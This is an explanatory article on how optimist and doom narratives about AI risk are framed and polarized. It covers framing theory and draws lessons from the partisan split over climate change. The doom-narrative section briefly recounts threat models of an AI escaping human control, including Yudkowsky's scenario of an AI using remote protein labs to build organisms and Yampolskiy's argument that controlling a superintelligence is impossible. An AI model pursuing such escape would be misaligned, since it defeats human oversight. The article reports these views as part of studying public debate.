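# How Polarized Framing of AI Risk Shapes Public Opinion and Policy

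## What are the optimist and doom narratives, and what does framing a risk mean?

Public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is often a contest between two narratives. In the optimist narrative, AI mainly brings economic growth, cures for disease and national strength, and the biggest danger is delay or heavy regulation. In the doom narrative, advanced AI is likely to escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. This contest became a regular part of politics after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within a year, Axios (2023), in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, divided participants in the safety debate into people who wanted to pause or sharply restrict AI development and optimists who opposed limits on innovation.

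Scholars had noticed the split before ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics from computing, literature, media studies and other fields in the summer of 2020. The academics complained that popular stories about AI were extreme. Optimistic stories presented AI as a cure for every social problem or gave it near-magical powers, while frightening ones had it overtaking humanity or taking people's jobs. All of the interviewees thought this was unhelpful, and they mostly blamed journalists, science fiction writers and technology companies seeking attention. The interviews show what specialists believed about these stories, but they don't measure how often the two narratives appear in the news, which researchers can count.

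### The optimist narrative

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote the best-known version of the optimist narrative. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that more intelligent people do better at nearly everything, from schoolwork and income to health and raising children, and that intelligence produced science, medicine and the modern standard of living. He thinks AI adds to everyone's intelligence, so it can "make everything we care about better". He forecasts a patient AI tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and artist, faster growth in productivity and wages, and even wars with fewer deaths, because commanders would have better advice. He concludes that gains this large make developing and spreading AI a moral obligation.

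Andreessen calls the fear of extinction from AI a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because evolution never gave it a drive to survive. In his view, it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also objects that people who predict extinction offer no test that could prove them wrong and no way to tell whether the danger is close.

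The rest of Andreessen's case concerns the motives of people who want AI regulated. He borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned to ban alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In AI, he argues, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe catastrophe is coming, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to shut out start-ups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reform of 2010, after which the largest banks grew even larger. In marginal notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objected that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when discussing its benefits but as only code when discussing its dangers.

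In October 2023 Andreessen followed with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Its most noticed line, quoted by 404 Media, was that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". The reporter thought Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since most critics of the industry are happy with technology in general. Still, the line matters here because it turns the language of safety against people who want to slow down. VentureBeat reported that he also named "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. His firm's blurb for a podcast about the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) is milder, and presents technology as a force for "growth, progress, and abundance".

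Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that supports much the same policy for stranger reasons. Its pseudonymous founders set out their reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and use more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive products of that tendency. In their view, markets adapt well because many people try many things at once. They argue that regulators reduce that variety when they restrict what people may try, and cannot model so complex a system well enough to steer it. The founders would therefore let the market discover what a new technology is good for. They profess no particular loyalty to biology as the basis for intelligence, and expect minds to move to other materials.

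Accelerationists look forward to intelligence that outgrows the human form. This puts them at odds with Andreessen, who denies that AI could ever want anything, although they are usually counted as one camp. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale who studies the AI community, said in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that accelerationists would press ahead even if AI wiped out humanity, because intelligence itself would have advanced. That is an outsider's summary, and surely few investors would endorse that view.

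Optimists still promise abundance and accuse those who warn of catastrophe of hidden motives. In *The death of humanity*, published in Fortune in October 2026, Messer (2026) argued that the catastrophe is not coming, that everyone promoting the story has something to sell, and that "the most magical age in human history" is arriving. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, groups Andreessen with David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser; Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia; and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has spent years calling warnings of extinction overblown.

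### The doom narrative

The most famous text associated with the doom narrative is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It drew attention because of who signed it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed it, but Meta's leaders did not.

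The sentence is milder than its reputation suggests. It contains no probability of extinction, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy proposal. Someone who thinks extinction quite unlikely could still sign it, just as someone can want governments to work on preventing nuclear war without expecting one. The Center for AI Safety wrote in the same release that it is crucial to address the harms people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

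Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, presents the doom narrative in its strongest form. Writing in TIME in March 2023, he asked readers to picture a civilization that thinks millions of times faster than humans and begins its life inside computers. He argued that it would not stay there, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences sent by email, and an AI could use those laboratories to build organisms or machines of its own. If anyone builds such a system under present conditions, he expects everyone to die soon afterward. He saw no plan to prevent this, and he was alarmed by OpenAI's stated plan to have a future AI work out alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

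The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) takes this argument from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast and compares it with one by LeCun. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more while rewriting itself. Nobody has ever managed that with complex software, and humanity could not try again after extinction. LeCun replies that AI will improve gradually, that every past technology led to countermeasures, and that each person's AI assistant will screen out hostile AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for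 anyone to keep a decisive lead.

Most safety writing proposes narrower measures than Yudkowsky's prognosis might suggest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In October 2025 another statement called for not building superintelligence for now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, placed it between the pause letter and the extinction statement, since it makes a definite demand but leaves ordinary AI alone. He noted that its loudest opponents mostly believe superintelligence is years away, and that if they are right, the ban would barely affect them in the meantime.

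By 2026 much of the concern had shifted to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. In June Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote most of the code the company merged, and that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing such an acceleration in AI development. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Fortune (2026) that it would be "insane" to hand control to a self-improving system that was not clearly aligned. The same year 1,224 employees of frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, signed a letter calling for the ability to pace frontier AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it opens much as an optimist's essay might, with the statement that AI could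 help create a dramatically better future, though "that outcome is not guaranteed".

This mixture of hope and fear is common among people who work on AI safety. Kaplan told TechTarget that people in the community he studied agreed AI holds both "incredible promise and incredible peril", and that he had never heard any of them call themselves a "doomer". Opponents use the word far more than the people it describes. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, called it a "group signifier", meaning that whoever uses it shows which side they are on and assigns the listener to the other.

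### Two binaries, often confused

The split between optimism and doom is different from the split between people who worry about existential risk and people who worry about near-term harms. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Near-term harms are those AI causes now or soon, such as lost jobs, bias, deepfakes, and harm to children and to communities near data centers. Journalists tend to label the first group "AI safety" and the second "AI ethics". People probably confuse the two splits because the existential-risk camp appears in both.

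The two oppositions cut the field differently. In caricature, the answers look like this:

| | Optimists such as Andreessen | "AI safety" | "AI ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be extremely capable? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, much of it is hype |
| Could AI escape control and kill everyone? | No | Yes | Negligible risk for the foreseeable future |
| Should governments constrain AI developers? | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |

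The ethics camp agrees with Andreessen about extinction but with the safety camp about regulation. Andreessen ignores the difference between the two camps when he calls safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers alike "paid to be doomers". A reader who knows only the optimist and doom narratives will easily mistake a researcher of racial bias for a doomer.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, trace how the debate came to be organized around the opposition between safety and ethics. The two groups were already in tension, but the pause letter of March 2023 made it public. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and some of its sharpest critics also wanted to restrain the industry. They argued that it focused too much on speculative risks and overlooked harm that AI companies were already causing. Press coverage, rival open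 letters and social media then hardened the exchange into two stereotypes, Ethics and Alignment, which the researchers capitalize to mark them as caricatures.

People on the Ethics side say that the Alignment side offers no evidence for its probabilities, draws its members from a narrow and privileged group, and diverts money and regulators' attention from people whom AI is hurting today. Researchers have since tested this last criticism, known as the distraction hypothesis, which is the claim that talk of existential risk reduces concern about near-term harms. People on the Alignment side answer that their critics dismiss the danger without an argument, use insults such as "fearmongering", and ignore how fast the technology is improving. They say that if uncontrollable AI is coming, work on algorithmic bias alone is futile.

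Bristow and his co-authors call the binary false for several reasons. Both camps distrust companies' commitment to responsible AI, want binding rules and support many of the same proposals. People within each camp also disagree with one another. Many people belong to neither camp, including accelerationists, security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and much of the population outside rich countries. Both the left and the right include believers and skeptics about uncontrollable AI. The paper's proposed remedies include institutions that give different teams responsibility for different risks, joint projects, empirical tests of disputed claims, public input into decisions, and "surprising validators", people who publicly admit that the other side has a point. The conference version, *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)* by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas,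 applies the same lessons to the dispute between accelerationists and advocates of caution.

The argument rests largely on press articles, blogs and social media posts. These sources suit a study of how a stereotype spreads, but they cannot show how many people hold which combination of views. The three researchers also concede that the two groups disagree about whether developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. Alignment people generally think they will, while Ethics people think the chance is negligible or nonexistent for the foreseeable future. Disputes about urgency, money and good faith follow from that disagreement. The binary therefore describes the split on this one question fairly well, but it is a bad way to sort people.

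Koçak and colleagues used an ensemble of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and checked the results for thirty speakers against the work of two human coders. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions by different speakers, and judged 82.0% of the 9,182 pairs to be incompatible. The share was 36.9% for jobs and 25.7% for AI's effect on human relationships. These speakers are split over extinction, but guests on one podcast, mostly there to talk about science and technology, are an unusual sample, and if the host favors people with strong views, few of their conclusions will be neutral.

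Bristow and colleagues note, much as Andreessen does, that talk of extinction can serve the companies that engage in it, because it makes their products sound powerful and can steer lawmakers toward rules that large firms survive and small ones do not. Andreessen concludes that governments should regulate less, while critics on the Ethics side want them to regulate present harms, which companies can avoid addressing by talking about a hypothetical superintelligence.

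Several recent positions fit neither pole of either binary:

- The writers of *Stanford, are you awake?* want governments to treat AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or aviation, which spreads gradually and which sector-specific rules can keep under human control. They reject both celebration and fear of AI in the abstract.
- Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* put human control ahead of speed, and join demands about powerful systems to demands about children and company liability.
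- Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom. Pinker is a psychologist.
- The large technology companies, in eNCA's account, occupy a "cautious middle". OpenAI's leaders speak about danger while they accelerate, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety while they work to keep regulation light. That middle is at least partly a lobbying position.

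NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) likewise presents the dispute as one among many perspectives rather than a clash of two sides.

### What a frame is

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others in a person's judgment. Political scientists use the word both for how a speaker presents an issue (an article can present AI regulation as a matter of safety) and for how a listener understands it (a voter can think of AI regulation mainly as a matter of safety). Researchers who work on framing effects study how far listeners adopt speakers' frames.

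Equivalence frames state the same facts in different words. In a classic 1981 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same programs by how many people would die, so that the certain option meant 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. Similarly, the same AI risk could be described as "a 5% chance of catastrophe" or "a 95% chance of no catastrophe".

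Emphasis frames draw attention to different considerations. In a 1997 study, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report focused on free speech and the other on public order, and students who saw the free-speech version were more willing to let the Klan march. Nearly all public framing of AI works this way. "AI could cure diseases" and "AI could escape control" are different claims, and both could be true.

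Emphasis frames are harder to study than logically equivalent wordings, where any change in the answers must come from the wording. When a message tells people that AI could escape control, some may give more weight to a worry they already had, while others learn of the possibility for the first time. Survey questions can also frame an issue. The organizers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reported in March 2026 that 80% of 1,004 likely US voters chose humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The question had no option for respondents who wanted humans in charge and light regulation.

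A frame is also narrower than a narrative. The doom narrative contains forecasts, a chain of causes and a judgment about what matters most, but a speaker can use a safety frame without any of these.

Framing may change what people think about an issue, how much they care about it, or how divided they are, and each needs its own measure. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. Four in five voters may favor a law on an issue that none of them would rank among their top ten concerns. Issue polarization occurs when opinions move into opposed camps, and averages can hide it. If half a country scores 5 out of 10 on support for AI regulation and half scores 6, and later half scores 2 and half scores 9, the average is 5.5 both times. The partisan gap, a cruder measure, is the difference in support between parties. If 70% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans back a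 proposal, the gap is 15 points. Affective polarization is dislike of the people on the other side. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel toward each party on a scale from 0 to 100. Two groups can agree on most AI policy and still despise each other, and words like "doomer" and "cult" affect that dislike more than they affect opinions of a bill.

### The expectancy-value model

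The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave framing research a simple formal core in a 2007 review, "Framing Theory". They took over from psychology the expectancy-value model, in which an attitude is a weighted sum:

attitude = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + …

Each *v* is a person's positive or negative evaluation of the thing on one consideration. Each *w* is the weight the person gives that consideration, and the weights add up to 1. In its pure form, a frame changes the weights but not the evaluations.

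Suppose a voter is considering a law to regulate AI. She believes it would make AI safer, and rates it +4 on safety. She also believes it would slow innovation, and rates it −2 on innovation. These numbers are made up to illustrate the model.

| What she has heard | Weight on safety | Weight on cost | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 − 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safety frame | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.8 − 0.6 | 2.2 |
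| Cost frame | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 − 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Both frames, equal weights again | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 − 1.0 | 1.0 |

Her support more than doubles in one case and falls by more than half in another, though she has learned nothing new about the law. If *w* is the weight she puts on safety, her attitude is 4*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 6*w* − 2. Every 0.1 of weight that moves to safety adds 0.6 to her support, and she opposes the law only if safety counts for less than a third of her judgment. A second voter who rates the law +4 on safety and +3 on its economic effects has an attitude of 3 + *w*. The same shift adds only 0.1 to his support, so frames should matter most to people with mixed feelings.

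Opposing frames shift the weights in opposite directions, so a person who hears both should end up nearer her starting point than a person who hears one. She returns fully to 1.0 only if the two shifts are equal. In the example, the safety frame shifts 0.2 of the weight and the cost frame only 0.1. If the shifts simply added up, safety would keep a weight of 0.6 and her support would settle at 1.6. Experiments fit this fairly well. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in 2004 that people who heard both sides of an argument tended to choose the position that matched their existing values. In experiments on urban growth and a hate-group rally, published in 2007, Chong and Druckman found that competition altered the influence of frames without eliminating it.

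Chong and Druckman give three conditions that affect how strongly a frame influences someone. The consideration it raises must be available, meaning the person already understands it; accessible, meaning it comes to mind at the time; and applicable, meaning it seems relevant once she thinks about it. A passing mention of "loss of control" should have little effect on someone who has never thought of software as something that could escape control. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, a frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it, and a weak frame presented against a strong opposing one sometimes pushed people further toward the opposing side. An extinction warning that its audience finds far-fetched could backfire in the same way, however often the speaker repeats it.

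Framing effects should also fade, because the considerations a frame raises come to mind less easily over time. If the safety frame's shift halves every week, the voter's support falls from 2.2 to 1.6 after one week and to 1.3 after two. If she then hears the cost frame for the first time, the weight on safety drops to 0.45 and her support to 0.7, whereas hearing both messages on the same day would have left her at 1.6. So the order and spacing of messages can determine the result. In work from 2010, Chong and Druckman tested competing messages over time and found that most people gave the latest message more weight, but those who had thought hard about the first one tended to stick with it.

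The optimist and doom narratives try to change both weights and evaluations, and the arithmetic separates the two. Calling extinction a global priority is mostly a claim about weight. Yudkowsky tries to change an evaluation when he describes how an AI would get out of its computer, since a law that prevents everyone's death deserves a far higher safety score than one that prevents a few accidents. Andreessen argues that AI cannot want anything, which would push the law's safety score toward zero. His line about murder adds a third consideration, the deaths that delay would cause. If the voter rates the law −4 on that and gives all three considerations equal weight, her support falls from 1.0 to about −0.7.

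Experts seem to disagree mostly in their evaluations. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and causal beliefs, and seldom over current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, so reminding either of them that it would be bad changes nothing. Evidence about how quickly AI improves and whether people could recover from a failure might change their minds. Koçak and colleagues studied arguments made on a podcast, however, and the public may be different. People who have never formed a view on either question are more open to being swayed by emphasis alone.

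The model leaves out who is speaking. A party cue, which is information about where a party or its leader stands, can settle a person's view before she weighs any considerations. Even without party cues, the model shows how an undivided public could become divided. Suppose two voters have identical values and identical beliefs about the law, and both start at 1.0. If one follows only people who talk about safety and moves to 2.2, while the other follows only people who talk about lost innovation and moves to 0.4, they end up 1.8 apart without either changing any belief about what the law would do.

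## How did climate change become a partisan issue, and how far does the comparison with AI hold?

In May 1989 Gallup found that 63% of Americans worried a great deal or a fair amount about the greenhouse effect. The issue was not yet partisan. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had promised in his 1988 campaign to counter the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect", and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty, which the Senate approved with little opposition. The political scientist Deborah Guber later compared Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that Democrats and Republicans differed little in their concern in 1990 but a great deal in 2010.

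### How the gap opened

| Year and pollster | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, Gallup | The effects of global warming have already begun | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2001, Gallup | The same | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2010, Gallup | The same | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2018, Gallup | They worry a great deal or a fair amount about global warming | 91% | 33% | 58 points |
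| 2022, Pew | Climate change is a major threat to the country | 78% | 23% | 55 points |

The first three rows are more useful because they use the same Gallup question. Between 1997 and 2010, the Democratic figure rose by 18 points and the Republican figure fell by 19, so the average of the two parties hardly moved. The question's wording changes after 2010, so the last two rows show only that the gap stayed very wide.

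The scientific evidence grew stronger throughout this period, but the gap did not close. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the research, reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2007 it called human responsibility for most of the recent warming very likely. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested about 1,500 American adults in a 2012 study and found that people with the most scientific knowledge and skill with numbers disagreed the most about climate risk, along cultural lines.

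Opinion also varies within the parties. In ecoAmerica's *American Climate Metrics Survey 2025, Article III* (2025), 73% of Republicans under 45 said they were personally concerned about climate change. That figure probably overstates their concern, because ecoAmerica campaigns for climate action and "personally concerned" is easy to agree with. Still, it fits a wider pattern in which Republicans sound less hostile when asked about concern than when asked how urgent the problem is or what the federal government should do.

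### Party cues

Most people have no time to study climate science or the details of an emissions bill, so they use shortcuts, and the position of a trusted party is among the easiest to use. Guber argues in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) that opinions usually harden and diverge because political leaders frame events for voters, who may follow these signals mechanically.

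The political scientist John Zaller gave the theory its standard form in 1992. He argued that a message changes people's opinions only if they notice it and then accept it. People who follow politics closely notice more messages, but they are also better at spotting and rejecting those from the other side. The most attentive citizens should therefore be the most likely to share a consensus when leaders of both parties agree, and the furthest apart when leaders disagree. Researchers can test this, because a view that people hold for religious or personal reasons should not depend much on how closely they follow the news.

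In the classic experiment, published in 2003, Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students a welfare proposal that was either very generous, paying about $800 a month to a family with one child, or very harsh, paying about $250. Students who weren't told which party supported the proposal judged it by its content, and liberals preferred the generous version. When Cohen did name the party, liberals backed the harsh version if Democrats supported it, and conservatives backed the generous version if Republicans did. The students said they had based their view on the content, and that other people were more likely to follow a party.

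Researchers had an unusual chance to repeat this with a real leader in Donald Trump, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 people before the 2018 midterm elections how much they cared about 20 issues, and asked the same people for their positions after the election. Each question, at random, mentioned that Trump took the liberal side, mentioned that he took the conservative side, or did not mention him. Answers ran from −1 (oppose the liberal position) to 1 (support it). A liberal cue from Trump moved the average answer 0.32 in the liberal direction among Republicans who did not care about an issue at all, and 0.22 among those who cared very much.

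The pattern reversed when the cue was conservative. Republicans who cared very much moved 0.18 in the conservative direction, while those who did not care at all moved 0.06, which could be chance. Caring about an issue seems to make people less responsive to cues that contradict their party's usual ideology and more responsive to cues that fit it. However, the margins of error overlap a good deal, and Barber and Pope could not check the result among Democrats, who had no leader as changeable as Trump.

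Party cues also change how arguments affect people's opinions. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested this in survey experiments, published in 2013, on offshore oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to young immigrants brought to the country as children. Each participant read one argument for the policy and one against it. The researchers varied whether each argument was one that people had found strong or weak in earlier testing. Some participants read only the arguments. Others also learned which party favored the policy and either that the parties were not far apart, with members of each on both sides, or that they were far apart, with nearly all members siding with their party.

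When participants heard nothing about the parties, or heard that the parties were fairly close, they moved toward the side with the stronger argument. When they heard that the parties were far apart, they followed their own party, even if it had the weaker argument, and were more confident in the opinions they reached. Participants in all of these conditions could read both arguments, but the description of the parties changed how much they used those arguments.

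The expectancy-value model can show what this means for framing if the party's position is added as another consideration. In the earlier example, the voter's support for an AI law was 2.2 after a safety frame and 0.4 after a cost frame, a difference of 1.8. Suppose she learns that her party strongly favors the law. She rates this consideration +3 and gives it three quarters of the weight.

| Frame she hears | No party cue | Her party favors the law | Her party opposes the law |
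|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.2 | 2.8 | −1.7 |
| Cost | 0.4 | 2.35 | −2.15 |

Her position now differs by only 0.45 between the two frames. A second voter who shares her beliefs but supports the opposite party ends up 4.5 below her after hearing the same safety message. These invented numbers illustrate why a message that works well in an experiment without party labels can have almost no effect once the parties have taken sides.

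Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans about climate change before and after the autumn of 1997, when the Clinton White House campaigned for an international agreement on emissions ahead of the Kyoto conference. National opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans did not, so the gap between them widened within a few months.

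Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, applied Zaller's logic more directly. Conservatives are more skeptical than liberals about both climate change and evolution. Tesler found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Party leaders seldom argue about evolution, so conservatives who follow the news get few cues about it. This difference suggests that a general distrust of science doesn't fully explain conservatives' doubts about climate change. In Tesler's comparisons across periods and countries, and in an experiment, opinion on warming also changed with the amount of ideological messaging.

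Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic leaders influenced climate skepticism more than Republican leaders did. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of skepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986 to 2014, and used automated analysis to track each party's messages in news coverage. Skepticism, including among Republicans, followed these messages, especially those from Democrats. They propose that this was a backlash. Republicans who hear Al Gore call warming a crisis learn that it is a Democratic cause and become more skeptical, even if the news contains no Republican denials.

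A correlation between polls and news coverage cannot prove that party cues change opinion, because Democrats talk about climate most when the parties are already fighting over a treaty or a bill. Merkley and Stecula therefore added a survey experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online task marketplace, and concluded that cues from the opposing party deserve more attention than researchers had given them. People on that marketplace tend to be younger and more liberal than Americans overall, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Other researchers have linked the fall in concern around 2009 to the recession, which may explain part of the Republican decline but not why Democrats were more convinced in 2010 than in 2001.

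If Merkley and Stecula are right, an advocate who recruits prominent supporters from only one party may lose as much ground in the other.

### Solution aversion

People may also reject a problem because they dislike the remedy, a tendency that Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University named solution aversion. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), they suggest that Republicans doubt environmental science partly because the usual remedies involve more government, which conflicts with their values.

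In the main climate experiment described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees during the 21st century. They then evaluated either a regulatory policy, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market policy, such as one based on innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those given the regulatory policy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those given the free-market policy. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

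Liberals did something similar on crime. Participants who favored gun control played down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Campbell and Kay argue from this that neither side is especially prone to denying facts.

The logic is odd, because disliking a tax has no bearing on how fast the planet warms. In the expectancy-value model, a voter who reasons this way lowers her rating of a law's benefit because she dislikes its cost. If the voter in the example cut her safety score from +4 to +2 because she hated the regulation, her support would fall from 1.0 to zero, and a new frame emphasizing safety would raise it by less.

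The samples were small, at 120 to 188 people per experiment, and only some of them were Republicans. If 30 Republicans read each version, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The direction of the difference is believable, but its size is too uncertain to rely on, and the researchers wanted larger samples. A later paper points the same way, though it tested something different. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) found that Republicans support preparing for the effects of warming more than they support reducing emissions. Solution aversion could explain this, because preparing does not require anyone to give up fossil fuels, but so could the local benefits that preparing brings.

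Adrienne Kafka and Campbell have since extended the idea to salience. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About* explains that people who repeatedly hear a problem paired with one side's remedy begin to disagree about whether the problem deserves attention at all. Supporters of the remedy exaggerate the problem, and opponents dismiss it. Their examples include childhood obesity, which became contentious after Michelle Obama promoted school lunch reforms, and COVID-19, on which Americans broadly agreed until governments proposed mask mandates and shutdowns. In the obesity case, a partisan figure promoted the remedy, so party cues could also explain the result. Remedies and partisan messengers nearly always appear together in real politics, and only an experiment like Campbell and Kay's can separate their effects.

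### Industry opposition and deliberate division

Neither mechanism explains why Republican leaders took the position they did. Organized opposition from industry is part of the explanation. Oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to resist limits on emissions. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to persuade ordinary citizens that climate science was uncertain. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes later found that 80% of the internal ExxonMobil documents they examined acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, while 81% of the company's newspaper advertorials expressed doubt.

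Conservative think tanks spread much of the skepticism about environmental problems, and Republican strategists took it up. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 skeptical books published between 1972 and 2005 and traced more than 92% of them to conservative think tanks. In a memo from around 2002, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty and to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming".

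It is harder to say how much of this reached voters directly. In an earlier study of news coverage, Merkley and Stecula found that politicians appeared far more often than organized skeptics. Industry money probably worked mainly by shaping what Republican politicians and conservative media were willing to say, and voters then took their cues from them. This happened slowly, and in 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, still campaigned on a plan to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. In 2022, no Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law Congress had passed.

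American University's *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* describes two views of the partisan divide over climate, drawing on a 2025 article co-authored by the sociologist Dana Fisher. On the intrinsic view, climate beliefs are a core part of political identity, leaders have come to believe the positions they take, and the two sides move steadily toward the extremes. On the instrumental view, politicians use the issue when it helps them, widening the divide when events draw attention to climate, so disagreement should rise and fall.

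Fisher and her co-authors examined data from Congress and media coverage in North Carolina, Ohio, Nevada and Florida, from 2013 to 2017. Polarization rose and fell over those years, often as different people entered or left the debate. Elections and policy battles drove it more than natural disasters or international climate talks did. The researchers saw this as support for the instrumental view.

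However, five years is a short period, and the public gap was already above 40 points when it began. A debate can rise and fall from month to month while its average level climbs over decades, so the finding does not rule out a slow hardening of identity. The study also concerns people who speak in public, and voters may keep a belief long after the politician they got it from has moved on to another subject.

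Guber, Jeremiah Bohr and Dunlap give more weight to outside events in *Time to Wake Up* (2021). They examined floor speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and found that the legislative agenda on climate adapted to these events and to news stories. The findings are compatible if a hurricane or a scandal prompts members of Congress to discuss climate change, while an election determines how sharply they disagree.

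### What reframing and alarm achieved

Advocates hoped that Republicans who disliked talk of planetary danger might respond to messages about green jobs, cleaner air or stronger communities. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested this idea in their 2016 paper, *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. Across two experiments, 1,664 Americans read a text that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risk, the economy, community life or health. Bernauer and McGrath then measured support for government policy, willingness to change personal behavior, and "environmental citizenship", meaning readiness to get involved as a citizen.

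The frames made very little difference to any of the three. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some estimated effects on policy support were fairly large, but they were negative and could have been due to chance. These results contradicted an influential 2012 study by Paul Bain and colleagues, whose wording Bernauer and McGrath had partly reused. A more hopeful result for advocates was that many people who did not think the problem serious still supported government action on it, though they overwhelmingly refused to get involved themselves.

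Bernauer and McGrath think most participants were "pre-treated", meaning that Americans had heard competing claims about climate for years before the survey and one more paragraph could not add much. They allow that people who know little about an issue, or have weak or mixed feelings about it, may be more responsive. They advised policymakers to keep risk reduction as the main justification for climate policy, since scientists and governments had already invested heavily in it and nobody had shown that another would work better. A null result from short texts does not rule out an effect from years of repetition by trusted people, which is how the original partisan messages worked.

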